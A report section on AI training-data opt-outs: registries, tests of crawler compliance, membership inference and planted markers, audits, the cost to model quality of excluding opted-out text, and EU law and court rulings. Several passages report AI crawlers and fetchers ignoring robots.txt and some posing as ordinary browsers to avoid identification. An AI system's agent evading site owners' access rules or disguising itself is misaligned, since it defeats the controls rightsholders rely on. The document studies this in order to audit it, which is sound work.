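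The wait can be much longer than this. A new model may be an old one with further training, so everything in the original corpus still affects it. Developers also use older models to write training data for newer ones, so some of what a model learned from the profile could pass to a successor that was never trained on it. If a developer checks the registry only when it downloads new pages, the 2018 crawl on its servers will go into every future corpus unfiltered. The newspaper's request should therefore apply to everything the developer is about to train on, whenever it was collected.

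Exclusion from future models may be enough for a newspaper that mainly wants to sell its archive to the next generation of AI companies. It helps the nurse less if a chatbot already in use can reveal to strangers which ward the nurse works on. In that case, the developer should filter the chatbot's answers immediately and also leave the profile out of the next corpus.

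## Checking that opt-outs were honoured

After the newspaper opts out, it will want to know whether AI developers complied. That could mean that their crawlers stayed away, that its articles are not in their training data, or that their models did not train on those articles. A developer can meet one of these tests and fail another. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, found 1,583 sites that barred OpenAI's GPTBot completely but let Common Crawl's CCBot fetch everything. OpenAI could have trained on Common Crawl's copies of those sites' pages without GPTBot disobeying robots.txt. And a crawler that ignores robots.txt may be collecting pages for a search index rather than for training.

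Crawler visits are the easiest to check, because the newspaper's own server records them. But they are little help in checking whether opt-outs in a registry of works were honoured. A developer has to fetch an article before it can look up the article's fingerprint, so the visit itself wouldn't breach the opt-out.

### Did the crawler stay away?

A web server logs each request with its time, the visitor's IP address and the name the visitor gives. Researchers can put up a site, forbid crawlers in robots.txt, and see which ones fetch the pages anyway. (They should ignore the first day, since the IETF's specification lets crawlers rely on a saved copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours.)

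Liu and colleagues ran two such sites from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's rules barred all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven followed the rules, including GPTBot, CCBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Meta's crawler. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the rules but did not follow them. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching them.

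This result is encouraging, but the test was small. The sites had only basic text and images that nobody had much reason to take, and the test would have missed a crawler posing as an ordinary browser. Hutiri and colleagues cite less encouraging research, in which bots complied less as the rules became stricter, many rarely checked robots.txt, and some posed as bots with more access.

Compliance is worse among AI assistants that fetch a page because a user asks about it. Liu and colleagues tested 23 third-party fetchers used by apps in ChatGPT's store. Of these, 20 never requested robots.txt, and only one both read and obeyed it. ChatGPT's and Meta's own fetchers obeyed it when the researchers triggered them in November 2024.

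ChatGPT's fetcher seems to have changed since then. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI services about pages on two test sites between September and November 2026. Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, while OpenAI's and xAI's never requested it. The test sites allowed all crawlers, so none of the fetchers broke a rule. OpenAI's fetcher could also in principle have used a copy of the rules saved by another OpenAI crawler. But Cui and colleagues had earlier observed ChatGPT-User fetching forbidden pages from their own server, and OpenAI's documentation now states that for fetches started by a user, "robots.txt rules may not apply".

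Site owners can't reliably check for themselves whether opt-outs were honoured, because some fetchers hide who they are. xAI's fetcher used the names of ordinary browsers and typically sent six requests per question. When Chen and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 of these requests, only 38 came from hosting companies. In a normal site's log, the requests would look like visits from several different readers. The researchers could identify them only because they had put a tag in every web address they asked about. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of similar behaviour, after Perplexity answered questions about new sites that had barred all bots. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

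A log also can't reveal where a page goes after a crawler has taken it. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, traced this by giving every visitor a slightly different page. They built 20 sites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks for details such as a home town, and filled the blanks with different random values for each visitor. Two months later they asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated at least two values that only Google's crawler had seen, its answer must have come through Google. (They required two because a chatbot might invent one by chance.)

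Of the 18 chatbots that returned any of the planted details, ten relied on the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, and many of those ten were run by a company other than the crawler's operator. A site that blocks every known AI crawler may therefore still supply content to chatbots through search engines, and might have to leave search results to prevent this.

Seiden and colleagues then took ten of the sites offline and barred all bots from the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned details from both groups. Crawlers had collected the pages while they were allowed to, so this doesn't necessarily show that any bot ignored the ban. The test also concerned pages that chatbots look up while answering, which an opt-out from training doesn't necessarily cover.

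### Is the work in the dataset?

Anyone can check what a public dataset contains. The newspaper can search FineWeb by domain, much as programmers search The Stack by username. Cui and colleagues searched FineWeb for 108 sites whose written policies forbid AI training and found 197,151 pages from 75 of them. Only 20 of the 108 had barred CCBot completely, so most of these pages probably entered the archive without any crawler breaking a rule. A developer with a secret corpus might have taken many more pages, and outsiders could not have counted them.

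To find copies at other addresses, the newspaper has to search the text itself. Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, does this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the software looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats with that half. A corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 steps, so a search is almost instant once somebody has built the list.

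The Allen Institute for AI used the same technology in *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool for its open OLMo models. A user selects a model's answer, and within seconds the tool displays training documents that contain long stretches of the answer word for word. If an OLMo model described the nurse's ward in the newspaper's phrases, the user could find the profile in the corpus, or the blog's copy of it.

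Both tools find only exact matches, so a search for a whole sentence would miss a copy with one word changed. The newspaper should instead search for several short, distinctive phrases from each article. A match in OLMoTrace doesn't prove that the model got the phrase from that document, since the same words may appear elsewhere in the training data or the model may have produced them without copying. This hardly matters for checking an opt-out, because the document is in the training data either way.

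### What a small site can learn from an EU summary

Outsiders can't search a secret corpus, so they mostly have to rely on the training summaries that EU law requires. The European Commission says these should list the top 10% of scraped domains, all large public datasets, the names of the developer's crawlers and the period in which they collected data. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

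The harbour photographer's 40-page site will almost certainly not be listed in one of these summaries, whether or not the developer used it, because the Commission's template ranks domains by how much content the developer took from them. A small company that had scraped every domain in Common Crawl's August archive would name only one in every 33,000.

The rest of the summary is more useful. If it names a crawler and gives dates, the photographer can look for that crawler in the site's logs from those dates, provided the hosting company still has them and gives access. If it names Common Crawl, the photographer can look up the site in the archive's public index. Neither check shows whether the developer kept the pages after filtering.

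How useful a summary is depends heavily on the developer. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a small open model released in 2025, mostly on public datasets, including FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and The Stack v2. The photographer wouldn't find the site's name in the model's summary, but could search the datasets it lists and get a fairly definite answer. If a developer relied on its own crawl, a summary based on the same template would give the photographer nowhere to search.

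Even a newspaper large enough to be on the list can't tell whether the developer collected its pages before or after the opt-out, unless the whole collection period falls on one side of that date. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that developers answer rightsholders' questions about particular domains, and the newspaper would have to trust that the developer had searched properly. The nurse isn't a rightsholder, so they would have to ask for a copy of their personal data under the GDPR.

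### Did the model train on it?

If the developer won't open its corpus, the newspaper can try testing the model instead. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A model learns to give higher probabilities to the words of its training texts, so the simplest test measures how well the model predicts the nurse's profile. If the predictions are unusually good, the newspaper concludes that the model trained on the profile.

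It is hard to tell whether a model predicts a text unusually well, because some texts are easier to predict than others. A model predicts a routine weather report well even if it has never seen it, and may predict an odd poem badly even after training on it. Stronger tests therefore estimate how well the model would have predicted the text without having seen it, for instance by training similar models with and without the text.

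Researchers usually measure these tests by their AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues found that the usual tests barely beat guessing on models with up to 12 billion parameters. In 2025, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried a much stronger test by training many comparison models of up to a billion parameters. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. For many individual texts, the result depended so heavily on randomness in training that it was no better than guessing.

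An AUC of 0.7 is of little use to someone with only one text to check. The table shows what that AUC would mean for a tester willing to wrongly accuse the developer in at most 1% of cases.

| AUC for one passage | Share of trained-on passages the test catches | Passages needed to catch 90% of trained-on collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 1.6% | about 410 |
| 0.60 | 2.5% | about 100 |
| 0.70 | 5.7% | 24 |

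(These figures assume that scores follow bell curves with equal spread, that passages are independent, and that the tester knows exactly how unseen passages score. Real tests would need more passages.)

At 0.7, the tester misses 94% of the passages the model trained on. If the developer had used half of the passages people asked about, roughly 15% of the accusations would be false.

A single short work is the hardest to detect because the model may have seen it only once among trillions of other tokens, and the effect on its predictions is small compared with the ordinary differences between texts. Across a collection, those differences partly cancel out, while training shifts the predictions in the same direction for every passage. This helps a newspaper with 100,000 articles but not a poet with one poem online. Popular works are also easier to detect because the corpus contains many copies.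 *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, although models had not memorised most of the books tested.

Dataset inference applies this to whole collections. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues combined many weak membership scores. They used half of the passages to learn which scores were informative, then ran a statistical test on the other half. Using up to 1,000 passages, they correctly identified which parts of the Pile, an open corpus, a model had trained on, and had no false positives.

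The test needs a second collection that the model was certainly not trained on but that otherwise resembles the first. If the newspaper compares its 2018 articles with last week's, the test may only detect that the news has changed. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that, on common test collections, simple programs that didn't use the model at all did better than published membership tests by relying only on dates and differences in wording.

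Unpublished drafts aren't ideal either, since they haven't been edited as published articles have. The photographer may be in a better position, with dozens of unposted pictures taken on the same afternoons as the published ones. For image generators, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025) reported in *CDI* that 70 pictures could be enough to establish with over 99% confidence that a model was trained on them. But they needed access to the model, which companies behind closed generators don't usually give.

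Closed language models present the same obstacle, because their owners seldom reveal the probabilities these tests use. Cui and colleagues instead took sentences from sites that barred AI crawlers and asked models to write the next sentence. Four closed models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, came close to the original in 382 cases in total. If each model received all 1,796 sentences meant for it, that is about 5% of attempts.

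I would not treat all 382 as memorised. The prompts gave the models the words in the missing sentence, so a capable model could sometimes have rebuilt a sentence it had never seen. Cui and colleagues found no false matches in their validation, but they ran it on OPT, an open model on which they could use a different technique.

Their timing is an even bigger problem for anyone who wants to check opt-outs. The sentences were all published before 10 May 2023, but the robots.txt files date from April 2024. OpenAI announced GPTBot only in August 2023, so a developer could have collected every sentence before the site it came from opted out. Proof that a model trained on a text therefore shows that the developer ignored an opt-out only if the text, or some mark in it, is newer than the opt-out.

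### Planting a marker in advance

The newspaper could add such a mark on the day it opts out. It would generate 1,000 random strings of characters and hide one, chosen at random, in its pages. When a new model comes out, the newspaper would measure how well the model predicts each string. If the model wasn't trained on those pages, the hidden string has a one in 1,000 chance of being the best predicted. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that random markers can give convincing evidence because the chance of a false match is known, while ordinary membership tests can't, because nobody knows how often they give false positives.

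Models don't easily learn these markers. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted invented sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They couldn't detect sentences repeated 100 times, and long ones repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of only 0.75. Larger models seem to be easier to test. In *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia looked for random-looking codes that happened to be in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. They could reliably detect codes that occurred at least 90 times, which is feasible for a newspaper but hard for a blogger with 20 posts.

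Developers may also remove markers by accident, because software that deletes repeated passages or gibberish is likely to flag a random string that appears on 1,000 pages. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi avoid this by hiding the marker in the wording. The owner has a language model write several versions of each text, publishes one and keeps the others secret. If a new model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions, it has probably trained on them. The researchers could detect test collections that appeared only once and made up less than 0.001% of the training data. The method still needs many texts, and few journalists would let software reword their articles. It would suit product descriptions or exam questions better.

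Seiden and colleagues suggest using their visitor-specific details to study training too. In principle, the newspaper could then learn both that a model had trained on its pages and which crawler had supplied them. But dividing the site's visitors among hundreds of markers leaves fewer copies of each in the training data, which makes them harder to detect. It would be more practical to use one marker for each of the five or six main crawlers and change them all on the date of the opt-out.

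None of this helps with articles that were already online. And if somebody copies a marked article to a forum that allows training, the model may learn the marker from there. A registry of works is supposed to cover that copy, so the marker would still be evidence that the developer had missed or ignored the entry, but not that a crawler had disobeyed the newspaper's robots.txt.

### What an outside audit would need

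An auditor with access to the corpus could avoid most of these statistical problems by searching it directly. There seems to be no public case of an independent auditor comparing a frontier developer's corpus with an opt-out list. The closest example comes from a lawsuit. In 2024, the New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI searched its training data for their articles, relying on computers that OpenAI had set up. After more than 150 hours of work, their lawyers reported that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the search results, which OpenAI disputed.

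A proper audit would start with a record that the developer consulted the registry. If developers query the registry online, the operator can keep a log, but the queries reveal a good deal about what is in their corpora. If they download the whole list, the operator can give them a signed receipt with the date and version. Neither record shows that the developer removed anything.

The auditor also needs to know that the corpus hasn't changed since training, because a developer could otherwise delete the registered works before an inspection. To make such changes detectable, the developer can compute a hash of every document, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until only one is left. It publishes that last hash before training. Changing any document would change the last hash, so the auditor can recompute it and compare. The developer can also prove that a particular page was in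 a corpus of 2.17 billion pages by providing about 32 hashes, or one kilobyte, without revealing the other pages.

Proving that a work is absent is harder. A sealed list of hashes can rule out only identical files, so the auditor needs to search the actual text or pictures, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The best approach would be to pick 1,000 registered works at random and search for each one. If none turn up, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of registered works are still in the corpus in a form that the search can find. Checking random pages from the corpus would be much less informative, because registered works are likely to be so rare that thousands of pages could contain none even if the developer had removed nothing.

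Finally, somebody has to check that the developer trained the model on the sealed corpus and not on a second one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives an auditor its data, its code and the intermediate versions of the model that it saved during training. A model usually predicts the data it has just trained on slightly better than other data, so the auditor can check whether each version matches the data it was supposedly just trained on. The method is still at the research stage, and a small amount of hidden data would be hard to notice. It would also require a developer to disclose nearly everything it considers a trade secret.

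The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these developers since August 2026, so it is the most obvious body to order an audit. The Commission says the office will check whether training summaries follow the template. But under the AI Act's recitals, the office should monitor whether developers meet their copyright duties without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. It could still ask whether a developer has a working process for applying opt-outs, and test it on a sample. A photographer who wants to know whether the opt-out for one picture was honoured would have to go to court.

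## What honouring opt-outs costs a model

Developers have less reason to resist opt-outs if their models do just as well without the opted-out material. Researchers can test this by training two models in the same way, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus minus the opted-out pages, and comparing their test scores. So far they have done this only with small models, which showed practically no difference on tests of general knowledge.

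### Training with and without opted-out pages

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, started from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl's archives. They removed every page whose site disallowed AI crawlers such as GPTBot or CCBot in January 2025, even if the site had allowed them when Common Crawl saved the page. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the original data and another on 100 billion tokens of the filtered data.

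On ten general tests, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the model trained without opted-out pages averaged 42.8%. The second model scored higher only because of Winogrande, a test with two possible answers per question, on which it led by five points. On the other nine tests, it averaged 41.1% and the first model 41.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so neither difference means much. Both models also scored close to chance on some tests, which therefore can't show whether leaving out pages made a model worse.

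Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out about another 4% of the tokens. The average again stayed within 0.3 points. But on narrower tests of factual knowledge, the model trained without opted-out pages did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims that people had written to fool language models.

They also tried adding opted-out pages back late in training. They took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without such pages and trained it on another 100 billion, adding large opted-out sites from one subject at a time:

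| Pages added back | News facts (Reuters-QA) | Medical research (PubMedQA) | Health and science claims (Pinocchio) | School science (SciQ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.1 | 61.4 | 44.5 | 90.0 |
| News | 64.6 | 61.2 | 44.7 | 90.2 |
| Medicine | 65.1 | 63.0 | 46.9 | 90.0 |
| Maths and science | 65.3 | 61.6 | 45.6 | 90.0 |

Only the medical pages made a visible difference, and it may not be reliable. PubMedQA's test set has 500 questions, so the gain of 1.6 points amounts to eight more correct answers. In a shorter version of the experiment, the medical pages didn't raise the PubMedQA score. The nine medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as the ten news sites. But if the last stage of training sampled evenly from its 4.5 trillion tokens, medical pages made up only about 0.2% of it. Such an effect from so little text would be remarkable, so the experiment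 is worth repeating.

The gap is small partly because much of the opted-out text stayed in the corpus. In the full version, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times article. After the removal, 0.267% still did, often because another site had republished the article. A content-based registry would catch more of these copies than robots.txt does, so honouring it could reduce a model's performance more than these experiments suggest.

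### Apertus

A Swiss team led by EPFL and ETH Zurich (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025, *Apertus*) used the same method on much larger models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The team ranked web domains by the amount of text each had supplied, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. They fetched each site's robots.txt in January 2025. If it blocked AI crawlers, they deleted everything from that site, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

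Applying late opt-outs this way requires little data, fewer than two million small text files. But it misses sites ranked below the top million, and the team kept pages from sites whose robots.txt it couldn't retrieve, including sites that had gone offline. The code is also less up to date on opt-outs than the web pages, because some of it came from StarCoderData, which reflects opt-outs only up to February 2023.

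According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, Apertus came close to the best multilingual test results among models with public training data, and matched or beat some models whose developers keep the data secret. Those results date from September 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since. The team didn't train a second version of Apertus that included the opted-out pages, so we can't tell from the scores whether, or how much, leaving them out hurt performance. The team also removed the most toxic 5% of documents in the main languages and used a training method that discourages models from memorising text, and either choice could have affected the results.

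### Using only openly licensed text

A much stricter approach is to use only text in the public domain or under an open licence. If an owner says nothing, the text stays out, as it would under an opt-in rule. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text for *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including research papers, old books, court decisions and code. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. They then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, because a page with one freely licensed photo may have a copyrighted article around it. As with The Stack, the people who chose these licences may not have had AI training in mind.

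Kandpal and colleagues compared datasets by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on FineWeb, an ordinary web dataset, scored highest on most tests. The model trained on the Common Pile scored highest on two tests of academic knowledge but did clearly worse on tests of everyday common sense. One of the common-sense tests, HellaSwag, seems to favour models trained on text about hobbies, sports and personal life, which the Common Pile has little of.

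They also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters. The first used 1 trillion tokens and beat older models of the same size and training length, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at code. The second used 2 trillion tokens and performed about as well as Llama 2, although the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size, beat both on most tests, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, at least 18 times as many, so the licences don't explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who wanted to train on 36 trillion tokens of openly licensed text would have to repeat the Common Pile far more often.

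Others have built on this work. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile. It did better than other open models of its size but worse than Comma and than models trained on legally riskier data. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch-first dataset whose builders require either written consent or a permissive licence.

In some fields this rule excludes a lot of text. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a biomedical model for which only 1,431 of 2,657 training articles (54%) had a permissive licence. The developer trained one model on all the articles and kept it private, then released another whose task-specific training used only the permissively licensed ones.

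### From 1% of sites to a quarter of them

Lawenda found opt-outs on only 1.3% of sites, while the Apertus team lost 8% of its English tokens by honouring opt-outs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies cover different countries and dates, and Lawenda counted sites rather than tokens.

Longpre and colleagues measured both in the same corpora. They estimated that the 3.4% of sites with restrictive robots.txt rules in April 2024 supplied 5.0% to 6.6% of the tokens. The average site that opted out therefore had about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much text as the average site overall. If all sites opted out at the 26.5% rate of the 2,000 largest sources of text, the share of tokens lost would depend on whether larger sites still opted out more often:

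| Share of sites that opt out | Size of these sites compared with the average | Share of tokens lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.5 to 1.9 times | 1.5% to 1.9% |
| 3.4% (April 2024) | 1.5 to 1.9 times | 5.0% to 6.6% |
| 26.5%, regardless of size | The same | 26.5% |
| 26.5%, with large sites still ahead | 1.5 to 1.9 times | 39% to 51% |

(The last column is the first multiplied by the second.)

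A developer's loss would rise from less than 2% of the tokens to between a quarter and a half. A quarter seems more likely, because most of the new opt-outs would have to come from small sites, which would lower the average size. To train for as long as before, the developer would have to use each remaining page about 1.4 times on average, or twice in the worst case. That looks manageable, since Kandpal and colleagues planned for up to six repetitions in their shorter run and still got good results.

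Losing particular subjects could be harder to make up for. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, nearly 45% of the text from large news sites was already off limits by April 2024. Fan and colleagues found that a model could do without news, but they never removed more than about 12% of their corpus, so nobody knows whether the result would hold if a quarter of the web opted out.

### Would a frontier model lose more?

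Leaving out opted-out pages takes little knowledge from a small model, because it would have learned little from them anyway. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles. Their model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without opted-out pages answered 27.5% correctly. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, answered 89.8% correctly without seeing the articles. It may have reasoned its way to some answers or learned the facts from other sites, but a model like that clearly has more knowledge to lose.

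Large models may also benefit from text that does nothing for small ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied training with plenty of computing power and little data, which is closer to frontier developers' situation. With enough training, models trained on the full pool of web text did better than those trained on any of the filtered selections tested, and large models learned something even from very messy pages. Each opted-out page could therefore be a greater loss for a frontier model. But developers normally throw away much of what they crawl, and could keep more of it to replace the pages they lose.

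Opted-out text is often better than average, so not all of it could be replaced this way. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models given further training without Books3, the book collection that the Danish Rights Alliance forced offline, were worse at predicting text than models trained with it. Newspapers may matter more in smaller languages. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), a Norwegian study, adding newspapers improved a model's average score by 6.4% over the base model. This differs from the English result, perhaps because fewer other sites repeat the same facts in Norwegian. Adding fiction lowered the score by 1.4% but made the model's writing more varied, so the tests may not measure what fiction contributes.

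Frontier developers can also buy licences from publishers that have opted out, so they would spend money to avoid some of the loss in quality. At the level of opt-outs in early 2025, the loss to a general-purpose model was probably small even without licences. The risk seems greater in medicine and in languages with few publishers. A university or volunteer project has less money to buy the missing text, so its model may lose more quality than a large company's.

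### Synthetic data and consent

Developers can also replace missing text with text written by a model. Suppose the newspaper opts out, but one company trains on its archive anyway. A second company then uses the first company's model to write a million articles and trains its own model on them. The second model learns indirectly from the archive, even though its training corpus contains none of the newspaper's pages and a registry check would probably find no match because the wording is new.

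How much this matters depends on what the first model writes. If it rewrites a particular article, the newspaper has much the same complaint as if the company had copied it. The company could avoid this by checking the article against the registry before the model rewrites it. If the model invents an arithmetic problem, it probably draws on almost nothing from any one newspaper. An explanation of last year's election is somewhere in between, and nobody can trace which articles it came from.

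Dataset builders disagree about whether to include text written by language models. Kandpal and colleagues left it out because it is unsettled whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) accepts synthetic text if both the model that wrote it and the source material have permissive licences or are in the public domain. But a model's licence is permission from the company that made the model, and doesn't show whether the people whose text trained it agreed.

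This gap affects their most impressive result. Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The model trained on MixtureVitae solved 53% of a set of school maths problems, against 6% for the one trained on the Comma data and 2% to 3% for those trained on ordinary web datasets. In a shorter run, removing the instruction, reasoning and maths material, much of it synthetic, cut the score from 47% to 3%. The material behind MixtureVitae's lead in maths is therefore also the material for which consent is hardest to establish. A developer can't conclude from the 53% that permissively licensed human writing would have been enough to reach that score.

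*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports another rule, under which frontier models could write the user's side of training conversations but only open-weight models, which anyone can download, could write the replies. This doesn't settle the question of consent either, since open-weight models may also have been trained on opted-out text. The team also used a text-recognition model whose licence treats any model trained substantially on its output as a derivative work. A novelist may wonder why the same reasoning doesn't apply to a model trained on their book. The team holds that a model isn't a copy or adaptation of its training data, but concedes that this is "a position, not a settled legal question".

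A stricter rule would accept synthetic text only from models whose own developers honoured opt-outs. Developers using this text would have to record which model wrote it and the cutoff date for the opt-outs applied to that model's corpus, which is January 2025 for the web pages behind Apertus. They would have far fewer models to choose from, and those models would probably be weaker.

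## Getting developers to consult a registry: law, codes and licences

A developer that checks a registry does extra work and ends up with less data, and the registry's operator usually has no power over the developer. The loss in quality seems small so far, but a competing company may still want a reason to accept it. No law yet names a registry that AI developers must query. The EU's AI Act comes closest, since it requires them to look for rights reservations, but it doesn't specify where.

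### The duty in the AI Act

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the company must identify and respect rights reservations made under the copyright directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". According to the Act's recitals, this applies wherever the company trained the model. But recitals only guide how courts read a law, and copyright law normally applies only within the territory that enacted it, so a developer that trained its model outside the EU could contest this.

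The duty could well cover a registry. If the harbour photographer reserved their rights in a free, official EU list, a developer could hardly argue that state-of-the-art technology could not find the entry. That argument would be much more plausible if the entry were in one of forty private lists with a few thousand entries each.

The European Commission told the European Parliament that the AI Office supervises every provider of these models, whether or not the company has signed any code. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, far more than it would save by skipping a registry check. But the office has to discover the violation first, and there seems to be no public case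 yet of a fine for ignoring opt-outs. The Act gives companies that build on these models a formal right to complain to the office, but not rightsholders such as the photographer.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice promised

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, a summary from a network of museum organisations, explains that under the code's copyright chapter, signatories must make someone responsible for their copyright policy and may not bypass paywalls or use pirated content.

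Measure 1.3 deals with opt-outs. Signatories promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable. They also promise to follow other machine-readable protocols adopted by a European or international standards body or identified through an EU-run process. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

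To qualify, a registry would need either a standard of its own or a place on the EU's list. The ISCC is an international standard for identifying files, but it has no way to express a refusal. The shared training signal has an easier route, because if the IETF adopted it as part of robots.txt, the signatories would already have promised to obey it.

The measure also covers signatories only when they crawl, so it doesn't apply when they download Common Crawl's archive or buy pages from another scraper. The duty in the Act has no such limit. Publishers have noticed the same gap in the companies' plans for the shared signal. In *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called it "window dressing" because the companies haven't promised to avoid either source. A registry check just before training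 would close the gap because it would apply wherever the developer got the file.

### The search for an agreed list

In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on which opt-out protocols to put on the list. It asked how feasible and widely used the existing ones were. It planned workshops to reach "a general agreement", followed by a list that it would review at least every two years (SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*). The workshop took place on 2 June 2026. Eight days later CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, announced that the Commission had published a summary, and described it as a step in a "continuing discussion" (*European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop*, 2026). No agreed list seems to have followed by early December.

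General agreement is hard to reach when the parties want different things. CEPIC asked the AI Office to recognise IPTC metadata, the fields for credit and copyright that photo software writes into a file. Picture agencies already use these fields, so recognition would mean little extra work for them. Developers would have to read the fields in every image, and would still miss the copy of the harbour picture whose metadata the forum had stripped.

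Asking about uptake also disadvantages a new registry, because owners have little reason to register works before developers promise to check it. The Commission could avoid this by listing its pilot registry provisionally, then reviewing after two years how many people had registered and what checking had cost.

However, the Commission can't require owners to register in order to refuse training. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration. The Commission told Parliament it wants to avoid circumventing the convention, and describes the registry as a "complementary means" of reserving rights. A newspaper that refuses training in robots.txt will therefore keep its reservation without registering. Developers will have to read the registry as well as all the signals they read now, which makes it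 less appealing to them. They would have more reason to use it if showing they had checked it properly reduced their legal liability for missed copies.

### What the Hamburg court required

Courts have disagreed about which refusals count. In late 2024, the Amsterdam District Court required a refusal that automated systems could detect and process in practice. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a ban on data mining written on an ordinary web page, in effect treating anything public online as machine-readable. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) compares these rulings with the most detailed one, from Hamburg's Higher Regional Court in December 2025.

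The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B dataset. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded his picture from a stock photo site whose terms restricted automated use, and used a trained model to check whether the caption matched the image. The lower court suggested in 2024 that such terms might be machine-readable, because language models can process ordinary prose.

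The appeal court disagreed, holding that software must be able to interpret the refusal and leave the material out without human help, not just capture the text. The court judged this by the technology available at the time of the download in 2021, when a crawler could not reliably work out what the site's terms meant. The terms didn't mention text and data mining by name, which made them even harder to interpret.

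LAION therefore won under the general exception in Article 4, and also under Article 3, an exception for scientific research. Owners can't opt out of Article 3, so a university building a dataset for research could lawfully ignore the harbour picture's registry entry, however clear it was. A company that later copied the picture from the dataset to train a commercial product would have to rely on Article 4 for its own copy, and so would have to respect the entry.

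### Plain-language notices and vendor defaults today

Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result for a download in 2025, and its reasoning is persuasive because reading terms has become cheap. If each of the 33.1 million domains in Common Crawl's August archive had 5,000 tokens of terms, a developer could have a small language model read them all for about $17,000, at $0.10 per million tokens.

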